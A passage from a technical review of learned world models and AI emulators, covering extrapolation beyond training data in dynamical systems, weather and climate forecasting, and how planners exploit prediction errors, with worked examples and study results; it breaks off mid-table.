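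### Adding causal structure to the latent state

An obvious remedy is to make the latent state itself causal. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, inserted a module between the encoder and the predictor. It learns a matrix A of influences between latent variables, with a penalty that is zero only when the arrows form no loops:

tr(exp(A∘A)) − d

Here A∘A is the matrix A with each entry squared, d is the number of variables, and tr sums the diagonal entries. A loop lets a variable influence itself, which raises a diagonal entry. Training first fits an ordinary world model, then fits the causal module, and finally adjusts the predictor to work with the module's output.

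To test it, they changed one variable, such as the position of a body, ran the simulator again and checked whether the model could pick out the new outcome from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, average success across eight base models rose from 12% to 24%, and the best cases rose from about 11% to 41%. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a simulated chemistry task, one model's success rate fell from 53% to 36%. Another model, which had identified ordinary next states 99.5% of the time, scored only 16% with the module.

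The causal module may not account for most of the method's improvement. Ding and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the three-body task. The base model succeeded in 11.5% of cases and the full method in 31%, but the method without its causal module reached 27.7%. Most of the gain over the base model must therefore have come from the rest of the training procedure.

The method also used the simulator's true state during training to tie latent variables to physical quantities such as position and velocity. Without this information, accuracy on ordinary next states fell from 91% to 9%. In the factory example, the equivalent would be giving the encoder the measured weight of each block. As long as every heavy block is blue, the weights would still not show the direction of causation, but repainting a few of the heavy blocks would.

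## Conditions that were absent from the training data

Repainting a few heavy blocks adds cases that the factory's records lack, but such experiments are often impossible. Weather records cover only the weather that occurred, and a machine's records may cover only its normal operation. A model's predictions for other conditions depend on the assumptions built into it.

### Two valleys, with data from one

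Imagine a ball in thick oil that rolls slowly into one of two valleys, a double-well system. Its position x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

The ball comes to rest at −1 if it starts to the left of 0, and at 1 if it starts to the right. Suppose every recorded run began between 0.1 and 2. Two models fit all of these runs perfectly:

- Model A uses x − x³ everywhere.
- Model B uses x − x³ above 0.1 and a constant rate of 0.099 below it.

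Starting at −0.5, model A settles at −1, while model B moves steadily right and settles at 1. More runs from the same range could never show which model is correct.

Göring and colleagues studied multistable systems, which have more than one attractor, and defined two errors that detect when a learned model is missing one. The statistical error compares how much time the real and learned orbits spend in each region. It measures how far probability has to move to make the two distributions match, and adds up this distance over all starting points. In the long run, the distance for model B is 2 for every start in the left valley. The topological error is the share of starting points that lead to the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. A learned orbit counts as correct if its Lyapunov exponents have the right signs, its largest exponent is close to the true value, and its attractor lies close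 to the real one. Model B fails for half the starting points between −2 and 2, so its topological error over that range is 0.5.

If a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin, regardless of how much the basin matters. A power grid model could have low values for both errors and still miss a small basin that leads to a blackout.

Göring and colleagues also proved that data from some basins generally cannot determine the dynamics in the others if the model can represent any smooth rule. Infinitely many such models fit the observed basins perfectly but have at least a fixed amount of error in the others. This holds whatever the training loss.

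Measurements in one valley can determine the other if the form of the rule is known. Suppose the rate must be ax + bx² + cx³. Three exact measurements in the right valley then determine a, b and c, which also give the rate in the left valley. Göring and colleagues proved that a single trajectory is usually enough if the list of candidate terms includes the right ones. Exceptions include a perfectly circular orbit, along which x² + y² cannot be distinguished from a constant. The learned rule can also be wrong if the list lacks the right terms. Without the cubic term, the formula above has at most two resting points, but the real system has three, including the unstable one at 0.

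Göring and colleagues trained three common types of model on one basin of the Duffing system, which also has two valleys. The models reproduced the training trajectories but not those in the other basin. The same architectures could learn both basins from data that covered both. When 20 models that had learned both basins received further training on only one, their error in the other rose about twentyfold.

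### A network that found the missing basin

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, got the opposite result on the same kind of system. Their version of the Duffing system describes an object with position x and velocity v:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −0.5v + x − 0.1x³

It comes to rest near x = −3.16 or x = 3.16. They used a reservoir computer, a network with random internal connections that never change. Its internal state r responds to the input u according to

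r′ = (1 − λ)r + λ·tanh(Wr + W_in·u + b)

Here λ sets how quickly the state changes, and W, W_in and b are fixed random numbers. The prediction is W_out·r. Training adjusts only W_out to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, and this minimisation problem has an exact solution.

Norton and colleagues trained a 75-node reservoir on the positions in ten trajectories, all of which ended at the left-hand attractor. The reservoir then received the first ten observations of a new trajectory and predicted the rest using its own output as input. It reproduced the right-hand attractor, and it usually predicted correctly where a trajectory would end, except near the border between the basins. With a wide range of starting points, training on one basin worked about as well as training on both.

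A harder test used a pendulum swinging above three magnets, where a tiny change in the starting conditions can change which magnet it ends up over. After training on 100 trajectories that all ended over the same magnet, a reservoir computer with 2,500 nodes predicted the correct magnet in 67% of cases. Guessing the nearest magnet was correct in 47%.

This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that many models fit the data and fail elsewhere, but does not imply that every training method will choose one of them. Norton and colleagues suggest that the penalty on large weights favours simple solutions, which happen to suit these systems, but they did not test this explanation.

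Their training data came from one basin but also contained information about the other valley. An object that starts fast enough on the right can cross the hump and settle on the left. Its whole path belongs to the left basin, but the start of the path reveals the forces in the right valley. The ball in oil has no momentum, so its data from one basin reveal nothing about the other valley. Consistent with this explanation, when the starting positions and velocities were all within 4 of zero, instead of 10, the reservoir missed the attractor on the right and produced a false one near x = 1.11.

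The reservoir's success therefore does not guarantee success on a different system. If the right valley had a patch of glue that none of the training trajectories touched, the same data would produce the same network, and its prediction there would be wrong.

### When a gradual change removes an attractor

An attractor can also disappear while a model is in use. Add a slowly changing outside influence h to the equation for the ball:

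dx/dt = x − x³ + h

As h rises from 0 to 0.38, the left resting point moves only from −1 to −0.63. It vanishes at about h = 0.385, a threshold called a tipping point. At h = 0.39, a ball that was resting on the left rolls to 1.16, the only remaining attractor. A model fitted at h = 0.38 and used at h = 0.39 has an error of only 0.01 in its rate, but its long-run prediction is off by about 1.8.

Small disturbances near the left resting point fade more slowly as h approaches the threshold, at a rate of 2 when h = 0 but only 0.19 when h = 0.38. A model that receives h as an input could learn from this slowdown that a threshold is near, but a flexible model still could not learn from left-valley data where the ball will settle next. Göring and colleagues point out that almost all earlier attempts to predict behaviour after a tipping point assumed some observations from the new regime.

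### Cyclones stronger than any in training

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records.

Sun and colleagues trained the weather model FourCastNet on different versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. A control version was the same size but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

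The networks trained on data that included strong cyclones predicted these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storms would strengthen for about a day, after which the pressure levelled off, barely falling below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Stable weather models tend to turn unfamiliar fields into familiar weather during long runs, and a similar tendency may have led these networks to weaken real storms in their forecasts.

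Standard tests did not reveal the problem, because all these networks were about equally accurate for global weather and weaker cyclones and predicted the storms' tracks about equally well. The training data included pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but those storms did not help, probably because they form differently from tropical cyclones and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

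FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to similar storms in another, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to much stronger ones. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific, but with those from another ocean, still predicted that Category 5 storms in the western Pacific would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The result was similar for the North Atlantic.

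### Dubai's record rainfall

The same distinction may explain why some AI models predicted the flood in Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over an area 100 km across. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks above 50 mm. FuXi predicted the timing correctly, but its peak was below 33 mm.

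Sun and colleagues examine whether a model extrapolates from weaker events in the same place or translocates, meaning that it learns from similar events of equal or greater strength elsewhere. Many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north had brought at least as much rain as fell on Dubai. Their analysis, which included fine-tuning the models on altered data, supported translocation and found no sign of extrapolation. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because they did not retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms.

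Whether an event lies outside the training data depends on what counts as the same kind of event. The Dubai storm was unprecedented for the region but not for the hemisphere. A storm stronger than any similar one on Earth would be a harder test of a learned model.

### Records and how to score them

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that conventional forecasts were better than AI forecasts for record-breaking extremes. The choice of cases explains part of the disagreement with studies more favourable to AI. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes only cases where the extreme event happened, so it does not count false alarms.

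Suppose there is a 20% chance that tomorrow will reach 45°C, and otherwise it will reach 35°C. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 37°C, which is 8 degrees too low if tomorrow reaches 45°C. Adding 3 degrees to every such forecast makes it look better on the hot days, when the error falls from 8 degrees to 5. But on the other days the error grows from 2 degrees to 5, and the average squared error over all days rises from 16 to 25.

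Many AI models produce a single forecast and learn to minimise the average error, so they rarely predict extremes outright. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* found that AI and physics-based forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, and that the rankings differed mostly because the forecasts were poorly calibrated. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score that corrects for calibration and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

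Models that produce a range of forecasts can represent a small chance of an extreme event without predicting it every time. In *Beyond the record* (2026), such models outperformed leading physics-based systems for most variables and forecast lengths, even for events more extreme than any in the local record.

### Gains near 178 cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, also tested models that produce a range of forecasts. They examined 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they compared about 50 forecasts per model with the same number from the main European physics-based system. They scored the forecasts of a quantity with

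CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ · average |X − X′|

Here y is the reference value, and X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the set. Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from y, and the second lowers it when they are spread out, so a set of forecasts is not penalised for reflecting genuine uncertainty.

For the 2025 storms, two operational models, FGN and a version of GenCast, improved on the physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. Both had been fine-tuned on recent weather analyses. FGN predicted storm position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms it could be scored on, and GenCast did so for 78%. The advantage in position was smaller for 2021 to 2023, when GenCast was better for 68% of 106 storms and another model, FourCastNet 3, for 58%.

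Both operational models underestimated peak winds, though the physics-based system was closer. Suitable training data can reduce this error. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training data also included a database of cyclones and which predicted cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models.

These four studies tested different things:

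| Events | Relation to the training data | Compared with | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Category 5 cyclones | stronger than any tropical cyclone in the reduced data | same network with strong cyclones in training | central pressure |
| Dubai rainfall | record for the region, but not for similar storms elsewhere | ERA5 | amount and timing of rain |
| Record-breaking weather | new records | physics-based forecasts | accuracy when a record occurred |
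| 178 cyclones | new storms, with strong cyclones in training | physics-based set of forecasts | position, CRPS and peak wind |

The results are largely compatible. The gains near cyclones show that AI models can predict rare, dangerous storms when the training data contain similar ones. They don't show that a model could predict a storm stronger than any in its training data, because Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove strong storms from that data. The results do conflict on whether AI or physics-based forecasts are better for local records. The newer results favour AI when the forecasts express uncertainty and the score counts false alarms. The controlled evidence that AI cannot extrapolate to much stronger cyclones comes from an experiment on one older model, which nobody has yet repeated on the newest ones.

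### How often extremes occur

Engineers and insurers also need to know how often extremes occur. Emulators that need little computing power can simulate thousands of years to estimate this, but the estimates depend on how accurately they simulate rare events. In *LUCIE*, Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2024) trained a small climate emulator on ten years of data and ran it 100 times for 100 years each. It produced extremes stronger than any in its training data, but made them too frequent for most variables. It was more accurate for rainfall and surface pressure.

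Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, found a safer use for an emulator. They trained one on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model. Run on its own, the emulator gave the wrong frequency of heat waves, even for events expected about once a decade. They then ran 400 copies of PlaSim to produce the heat waves and used the emulator only to forecast which copies were heading towards one. An algorithm duplicated the promising copies, stopped others and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. The resulting frequencies were accurate even for events expected once in tens of thousands of years, and for the rarest events the method needed up to about 100 times less computation.

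### Emulators in a warming climate

Climate change alters the usual conditions as well as the extremes. LUCIE was trained on data from a warming climate, but Guan and colleagues found that its long runs had a steady climate with no warming. This is unsurprising because LUCIE's only outside inputs are sunlight and terrain, which are the same in every simulated year, so it has no information about rising greenhouse gases. A fixed rule with the same inputs each year will normally settle into one set of yearly statistics.

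Adding carbon dioxide as an input risks letting a model infer the date, because carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period. The model can then learn when particular events happened, such as a strong El Niño. The organisers of AIMIP Phase 1 therefore excluded carbon dioxide and supplied sea-surface temperatures instead. Henn and colleagues think this exclusion probably explains why ACE2.1 failed to capture the warming trend, since a similar earlier version with carbon dioxide had succeeded. That success doesn't show that the earlier version had learned how carbon dioxide warms the air, because carbon dioxide and air temperature rose together.

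The models were trained on data up to 2014, except DLESyM, whose data ran to mid-2016. One test was whether they reproduced the faster warming from 2015 to 2024. Another raised all sea-surface temperatures by 2 or 4°C. There are no observations to compare with the second test's results, but physical models predict that air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and air over land warms more.

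| Models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Air over the sea in the warmer-sea test | Air over land in the warmer-sea test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | fairly accurate | warms about as expected | warms more than over the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | fairly accurate | warms | warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | underestimated | warms too little | cools |

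In some models, land cooled when the sea warmed, which is physically implausible. One possible cause is that some models receive a fixed placeholder over land instead of a sea temperature, so warming the sea creates a contrast between the two that was absent from training. But ArchesWeather also uses fixed placeholders and its land did not cool, while ACE2.1 cooled over land without them. DLESyM did well without built-in physical equations, so a plausible response doesn't require a hybrid design like NeuralGCM's.

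Most of the models had reproduced the effects of El Niño about equally well, so their results on that test did little to predict these differences. The recent warming trend was more informative, since the three models that underestimated it also simulated cooling over land, while the others did not. With so few models, some of them closely related, this could be a coincidence.

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator under the conditions of 6,000 years ago, when the average pattern of winds and heating at the sea surface was different but few values lay far outside the training range. The emulator reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons well but reproduced interactions deep in the ocean poorly. Later stages of training reduced the usual mean squared error without reliably improving the results for the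 ancient climate.

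## Planners that steer a model to where it is wrong

Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data to test how it handles unfamiliar ones. A planner can take a model into unfamiliar conditions without any change to the training data, by searching for plans with good predicted outcomes. A plan's predicted outcome may be good because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, and the search selects for both equally. When a planner or policy benefits from the model's errors in this way, researchers call it model exploitation.

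### The best of a thousand equal plans

Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error, so it overestimates that plan by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The average overestimate would be 1.5 standard deviations with ten plans and 4.9 with a million. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with naming this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

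The only harm here is disappointment, since any other plan would have worked equally well. Searching can still help when plans differ in quality. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the highest of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 times the errors' standard deviation above average. Half of that lead comes from the plan's true value, so the chosen plan is still much better than a typical one.

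Search becomes harmful when the model makes larger errors on some plans than on others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plans resemble the training data and have a true value of 0, and the model's scores for them are typically off by 0.1. The other 100 are unusual and have a true value of −2, and their scores are typically off by 2. The best score is about 0.3 among the familiar plans and 3.0 among the unusual ones, so the planner will almost always choose an unusual plan and end up 2 points worse off than with a familiar one. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk in planners that search in rounds, because each round concentrates on action sequences whose scores are raised by the model's error.

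### When more search makes a plan worse

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in the cross-entropy method, a common way to search for plans. In each round, their planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and sampled the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. They ran it for 30 rounds with the DINO-WM model on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. After every round, they executed the current plan in the simulator.

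The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through all 30 rounds of the standard search. By the 30th round, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The measure counts a problem as solved even if one early plan succeeded by luck, so the low values may mean little. In the data for the Wall task, some recorded positions disagreed with the images, and the failing plans exploited the mismatch. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, the success rate on Wall was 82%. Faulty data therefore explains much of the failure on Wall, but the planner's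 final plan also failed on 47% of the problems it had solved earlier when used with a different model on Reacher, a simulated arm.

Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. The failing plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

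### The return bound and short rollouts

Model exploitation was a familiar problem before these models existed. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, studied it in policies trained on a model's rollouts. They proved a lower bound on the policy's real return, which is the sum of its rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ:

real return ≥ predicted return − 2γr(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)² − 4rp/(1 − γ)

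Here r is the largest possible reward. The model error m is the distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state and reward, averaged over states that the previous policy visited, at the time step where this average is largest. The policy change p is the largest distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. Both distances are total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

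The proof compares the new policy in the model with the old policy in reality, and then the old policy in reality with the new policy in reality. Both comparisons involve the change of policy, so p counts twice in the first deduction. That deduction covers the different states the policies and the model lead to, and the last term covers the immediate effect of choosing different actions.

The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The first deduction grows with the square of H because one error can put the rollout in a wrong state for all the steps that follow. The chance that the rollout and reality have diverged by step t is at most about tm, and summing this over H steps gives a total proportional to H²m. With r = 1, m = 0.01 and no change of policy, the deduction is 1.8 for a horizon of 10 steps and 198 for a horizon of 100. The largest possible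 returns are 10 and 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing over the longer horizon.

Janner and colleagues therefore started many short rollouts from states recorded in the real environment. Errors then accumulate over only k steps, and the policy has less opportunity to lead the model into unfamiliar states. The deduction for model error becomes 2rkm/(1 − γ). In the example, using single-step rollouts reduces it from 198 to 2.

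A drawback of these rollouts is that their starting states come from the old policy. The bound for short rollouts includes a deduction for this. Each extra step reduces that deduction in proportion to γᵏp but adds a deduction for model error in proportion to m + 2p, and the addition is always larger than the reduction. Taken literally, the bound is best at k = 0, when the model isn't used at all.

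Janner and colleagues found this too pessimistic, because models trained on more data lost less accuracy as the policy changed. If m′ is the model's error under the new policy, an extra step improves the bound when m′ is below γᵏp. For example, with γ = 0.99 and m′ = 0.9p, the best length is 11 steps.

In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule increased rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the policy less well, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The predicted and real returns agreed closely, so there was little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors. The method also used an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, so short rollouts may not fully explain these results.

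### Accurate models that choose badly

A year later, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) examined a different assumption, that a more accurate model leads to better control. Training maximises the likelihood of the next state, meaning the probability the model gives to what happened, whereas the controller selects actions to maximise reward. They compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot. Higher likelihood on expert data tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend for likelihood on data from the whole range of states.

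Lambert and colleagues also took one cart model and searched for a change to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model can be accurate and still lead to poor control, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. Giving more weight to training data near the best trajectory helped when data were scarce, but this requires knowing that trajectory in advance.

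A planner can make a worse choice with a more accurate model. Suppose a robot has to push a block as far as possible, and its three plans would move the block 0, 1 and 2 metres. The planner picks the best plan if its model predicts 3, 4 and 5 metres, even though the average squared error is 9. A model that predicts 2, 1 and 0 metres has an average squared error of about 2.7, but leads the planner to pick the worst plan.

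Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated these two kinds of error in four families of latent world model on four tasks. For each starting state, they compared the predicted and real outcomes of 300 action sequences and split the error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. They then used the simulator's true outcomes to correct one part at a time. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the part that differed improved the ranking of plans more, even though it left a larger total error.

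An error common to all the predictions can still matter. Suppose the goal is to move the block exactly 2 metres and the model predicts 3, 4 and 5 metres for the three plans. The planner will choose the plan with the 3-metre prediction because it is closest to the goal, but that plan doesn't move the block at all. In a separate test of LeWM, Min and colleagues got better results on two tasks by correcting the common error. They also trained models to predict the differences between actions more accurately. Some did, but the experiments did not confirm that this raised the planner's success rate.

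### The gap that limits a planner's loss

In July 2026, You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, derived a bound directly for planners. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u, such as its final distance from the goal, and D̂(u) the cost that the model predicts. The planner chooses the plan û with the lowest predicted cost, while the plan with the lowest true cost is u*. Since D̂(û) is no higher than D̂(u*),

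D(û) − D(u*) ≤ [D(û) − D̂(û)] + [D̂(u*) − D(u*)]

The first bracket is how far the model underestimates the cost of the chosen plan, and the second is how far it overestimates the cost of the best one. Neither can exceed the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans considered, so the planner's loss is at most twice that gap.

The paper's abstract attributes the planner's loss only to the gap between predicted and true cost for the chosen plan, which is false. Suppose the model correctly predicts a cost of 5 for the chosen plan but predicts 6 for a plan whose true cost is 1. The chosen plan's cost is 4 higher than the alternative's, even though the gap for the chosen plan is zero.

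Average prediction error on the training distribution does not bound the largest gap. If the planner visits some states 100 times as often as they occur in the data, the model's average squared error on the states it visits can be up to 100 times larger. If the planner visits states that never occur in the data, the error has no limit, because a model can be perfect on the data and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. You et al. call a plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost a "hole". Accuracy still helps if it extends to the plans under consideration. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves that a small rollout error on a particular plan keeps the error in that plan's cost small, if small changes in the predicted states cause only small changes in cost.

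A second bound limits the planner's loss for models with linear latent dynamics. It adds the model's error near the training data to an error that grows with distance from that data, then multiplies the sum by a factor that accounts for how errors accumulate during the rollout. In synthetic tests, the planner lost nothing when the real system was linear or when its actions kept the state within the region covered by the data. In the other two cases, it lost 0.61 and 11.9. The corresponding bounds were 20.5 and 564, so the bound held but was roughly 30 to 50 times the actual loss.

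You et al. also trained latent world models on Push-T and on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, with three runs for each of two training methods. Three Push-T models trained on single steps had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with validation loss and 0.62 with the accuracy of rollouts on states that the planner could reach.

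With only 12 runs, both correlations are imprecise, and a moderate link between validation loss and success is still possible. Selecting models by the accuracy of their reachable rollouts worked no better than selecting them by success. Training on multi-step rollouts raised average success on Push-T from 84.7% to 91.3%, partly because one single-step run was weak. It made almost no difference on TwoRoom.

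### The recoloured canvas again

Prediction error was also a poor guide to success in the Push-T tests by Maes and colleagues, where recolouring the canvas cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6%. The 50.8% came from a difficult setting, in which starts and goals were taken from random movements. When they were taken from expert recordings, LeWM succeeded in 94% of trials and DINO-WM in 92%.

DINO-WM had therefore already dropped from 92% to 20% before any colour change. The new canvas lowered its score less than LeWM's, but DINO-WM also started from a lower score. LeWM did well on backgrounds close to white and on green ones, which match the target in the normal scene, but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. All these robustness tests cover a single task.

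TD-MPC2 may be an example of a planner exploiting its model's errors. It succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials when it learned from expert recordings alone, although it performs well on other tasks when it can collect its own data. Its learned policy chose actions that moved the latent state away from the training data, and Maes and colleagues suspect that these actions led to false predictions. Failure on a recoloured canvas is a weaker example of exploitation, because the encoder may encode the scene incorrectly before any search begins.

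### Failures with other causes

Some planners fail even though their model predicts well. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom. The planner minimised the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. This distance stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could lower the planner's cost. Better predictions would not have corrected this cost, and the model's predictions were still fairly good 75 steps ahead, while the planner planned at most 25 steps ahead.

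Planning can also fail because the search is too limited. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the true dynamics and found that a planner with a fixed number of attempts could still miss good plans. Comparing the predicted and true outcomes of the chosen plan helps distinguish these causes. If the planner is exploiting the model, the predicted outcome will be much better than the true one. In the other two cases, the prediction may be accurate even though the plan fails.

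### Penalties and shorter rollouts

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. In the example with 100 unusual plans, suppose each plan's penalty is three times its typical error. The best unusual plan then scores about 3 − 6 = −3 and the best familiar one about 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the planner picks the familiar plan. However, the planner would usually also reject an unusual plan with a true value of 2, which would score −4 on average.

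The size of the error also has to be estimated, often from how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Running several models takes more computing power, and they can all make the same mistake, as when three separately trained DreamerV3 models failed to respond to lower friction.

A limit on rollout length is simpler, but a fixed limit treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) instead ended each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a threshold, so rollouts could be long in familiar regions and short elsewhere. On simulated robots, the method learned from less data and reached better final performance than earlier methods of the same type. With any limit, however, a planner can miss later rewards. If it looks 15 steps ahead, it cannot find a route whose reward comes after 50 unless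 it also has an estimate of the value of the state where the rollout stops.

### Detecting unfamiliar predictions

Novelty detection penalises predicted states that look unlike the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as a DINO-WM model. It reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly, so they added its reconstruction errors along the rollout to the plan's cost:

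total cost = distance from goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors)

Jing and Boularias tested the penalty on simulated particle piles, ropes and cloths, measuring how far the final arrangement was from the goal. With the penalty, the average distance fell from 0.391 to 0.362 for particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for cloth. Each average covers only five scenes, and the results use the best of the tested weights w for each task, so they probably overstate the benefit. With a smaller weight, the result for particles was worse than without the penalty. If the weight is too large, staying in familiar states counts for more than reaching the goal. They note that the method also discourages unseen states that might be useful.

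A planner can also find bad plans whose predicted states look normal. Tian and colleagues measured how often several novelty scores ranked a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one. The best score based on predicted states did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Cube, 95% of the failed plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. Tian and colleagues applied the scores after the search, whereas Jing and Boularias used theirs during it, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

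Tian and colleagues' own remedy is to check whether the predicted states match the planned actions. The models they studied predict one state for every five actions. A small network estimates the sum of those five actions from two successive predicted states. It estimates the sum because many different sequences of five actions connect the same two states. If the plan moves the agent 5 units to the right but the network estimates a movement of only 2, the plan gets a penalty.

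This round-trip check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and it increased planning time by only 0.2% to 3.1%. On Cube, it raised success from 70% to 81% even when the robot replanned as it went, so replanning alone had not removed the problem. The check can miss an error when the predicted states agree with the actions but the real outcome doesn't, for instance because an unseen obstacle is in the way.

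Another option is to search less. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to judge plans that come from elsewhere, then makes short corrections to them. This gives the search fewer chances to find the model's errors, but the planner then depends on the quality of the plans it is given.

### Deciding when a model is good enough

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, November 2026), a world model generates a video of what would follow each possible action, and a planner compares the outcomes. The paper's method, CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), estimates whether the data are good enough to support a decision and chooses a remedy if they aren't.

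The certificate compares the planner's choice with each alternative. It takes the predicted advantage of the choice and subtracts an allowance for model error and limited data. In the simplest case, the chosen action makes up a share p of similar training examples and the alternative a share q, and the certificate is

predicted advantage − e × √(1/p + 1/q)

Here e is the model's typical error in comparing actions, estimated on held-out data. It excludes errors common to all actions. Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.1, e is 0.02 and p is 0.5. If the alternative makes up a quarter of the examples, the certificate is about 0.05, which supports the choice. If it makes up 1%, the certificate is about −0.1, because there is too little data to rule out that the alternative is better. An ordinary uncertainty penalty would make the planner avoid the rare action, whereas under CURE its rarity is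 a reason to collect data.

CURE first computes certificates for three versions of the model. One is trained in the ordinary way, another with more weight on rare actions, and the third with more weight on both rare actions and the actions the planner tends to choose. If no version passes, CURE executes some of the rare actions, adds the recordings to the data and retrains. Otherwise it keeps the version with the largest margin. When the model cannot separate the leading actions, CURE generates more videos of the leading actions that have enough data.

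Kim and colleagues measured regret in a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, using a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. The 22% of decisions that the certificate approved had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was chosen by a standard measure of video quality, their average regret was 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

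They also varied how often the training examples departed from a default action. The table gives the average regret over four sets of tests: a kicked ball, a robot arm, pushed blocks in simulation, and pushed blocks on real video.

| Method | 0.5% other actions | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
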